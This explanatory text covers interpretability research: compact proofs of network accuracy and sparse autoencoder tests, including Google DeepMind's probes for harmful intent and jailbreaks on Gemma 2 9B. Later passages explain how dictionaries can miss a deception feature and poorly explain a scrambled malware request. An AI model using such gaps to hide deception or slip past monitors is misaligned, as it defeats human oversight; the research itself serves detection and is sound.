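A proof must allow for the worst case of anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a network contributes f, which is either 0 or 10, and another contributes 10 − f, give or take 1. Their sum is always at least 9. A short proof that bounds the parts separately must allow for f = 0 and a second contribution of −1, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least −1. If researchers know that the second part depends mainly on f, they can add its average value for each f to the first part and bound only the remaining variation of 1 separately. The guarantee is then 9 again. This is how the trick in the table works.

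Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplification was closer to what the network did tended to give stronger guarantees. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for judging both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that why such errors don't add up in practice often has no short explanation. They also tested only very small networks, with one layer and no blocks of neurons.

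Even a strong guarantee can apply only to average accuracy. A lower bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 possible inputs without a guarantee, although the network gets almost all of them right.

### Tests on new data and practical tasks

If a dictionary contains the concepts a model uses, classifiers built from a few latents should keep working when the data change. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on prompts with harmful intent, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks (additions to a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on others.

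A linear probe on the activation vector was nearly perfect, even on the new data. The best single latent could not even fit the training examples. About 20 latents together fitted them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The dictionary must have discarded useful information about harmful intent, because a linear probe on its reconstruction did significantly worse on the new data than one on the original vector. The lack of a single latent for intent can't explain this gap, since the probe could combine latents freely. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case even a good dictionary would have no latent for it.

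*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes more broadly, including in settings where a concept is hard to detect. Probes on latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results.

Tests on the latents themselves can be too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models, but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at random values or let them move only slightly from those values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's answers, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders trained on models with random weights had interpretability and reconstruction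 scores similar to those for trained models.

In one version of the comparison with partly random autoencoders, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, so a latent could learn a good deal. The results show that the scores are poor at detecting distorted directions, but not that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

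### When the loss is acceptable

Smith and colleagues argue that a decent approximation may be enough for many purposes, such as investigating a strange failure. In their own project, they learned from latents that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. They could then check the data directly and correct it, regardless of how much of the model the dictionary had failed to describe. (Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could achieve similar results.) The DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these tests, but kept them as a tool for exploration.

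An incomplete description is much less useful for showing that something is absent. If no latent for deception appears in a dictionary, the model may have no such feature, or the feature may be one of the many the dictionary missed. The average error does not show which is true, because a feature active on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to it.

Weighting inputs by their frequency in ordinary text is also wrong for safety, because an attacker can send the same unusual prompt thousands of times. An input that is extremely rare in the training data may therefore be common in use. The scrambled request for malware was one such rare input, and the latents explained almost nothing about how the model handled it.

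Measuring the error separately for each input would catch a case like that, because the residual there is large. But it could miss a weak feature that a later layer uses. In an activation vector of length 20, a missing feature of strength 1 makes up only 0.25% of the squared length.
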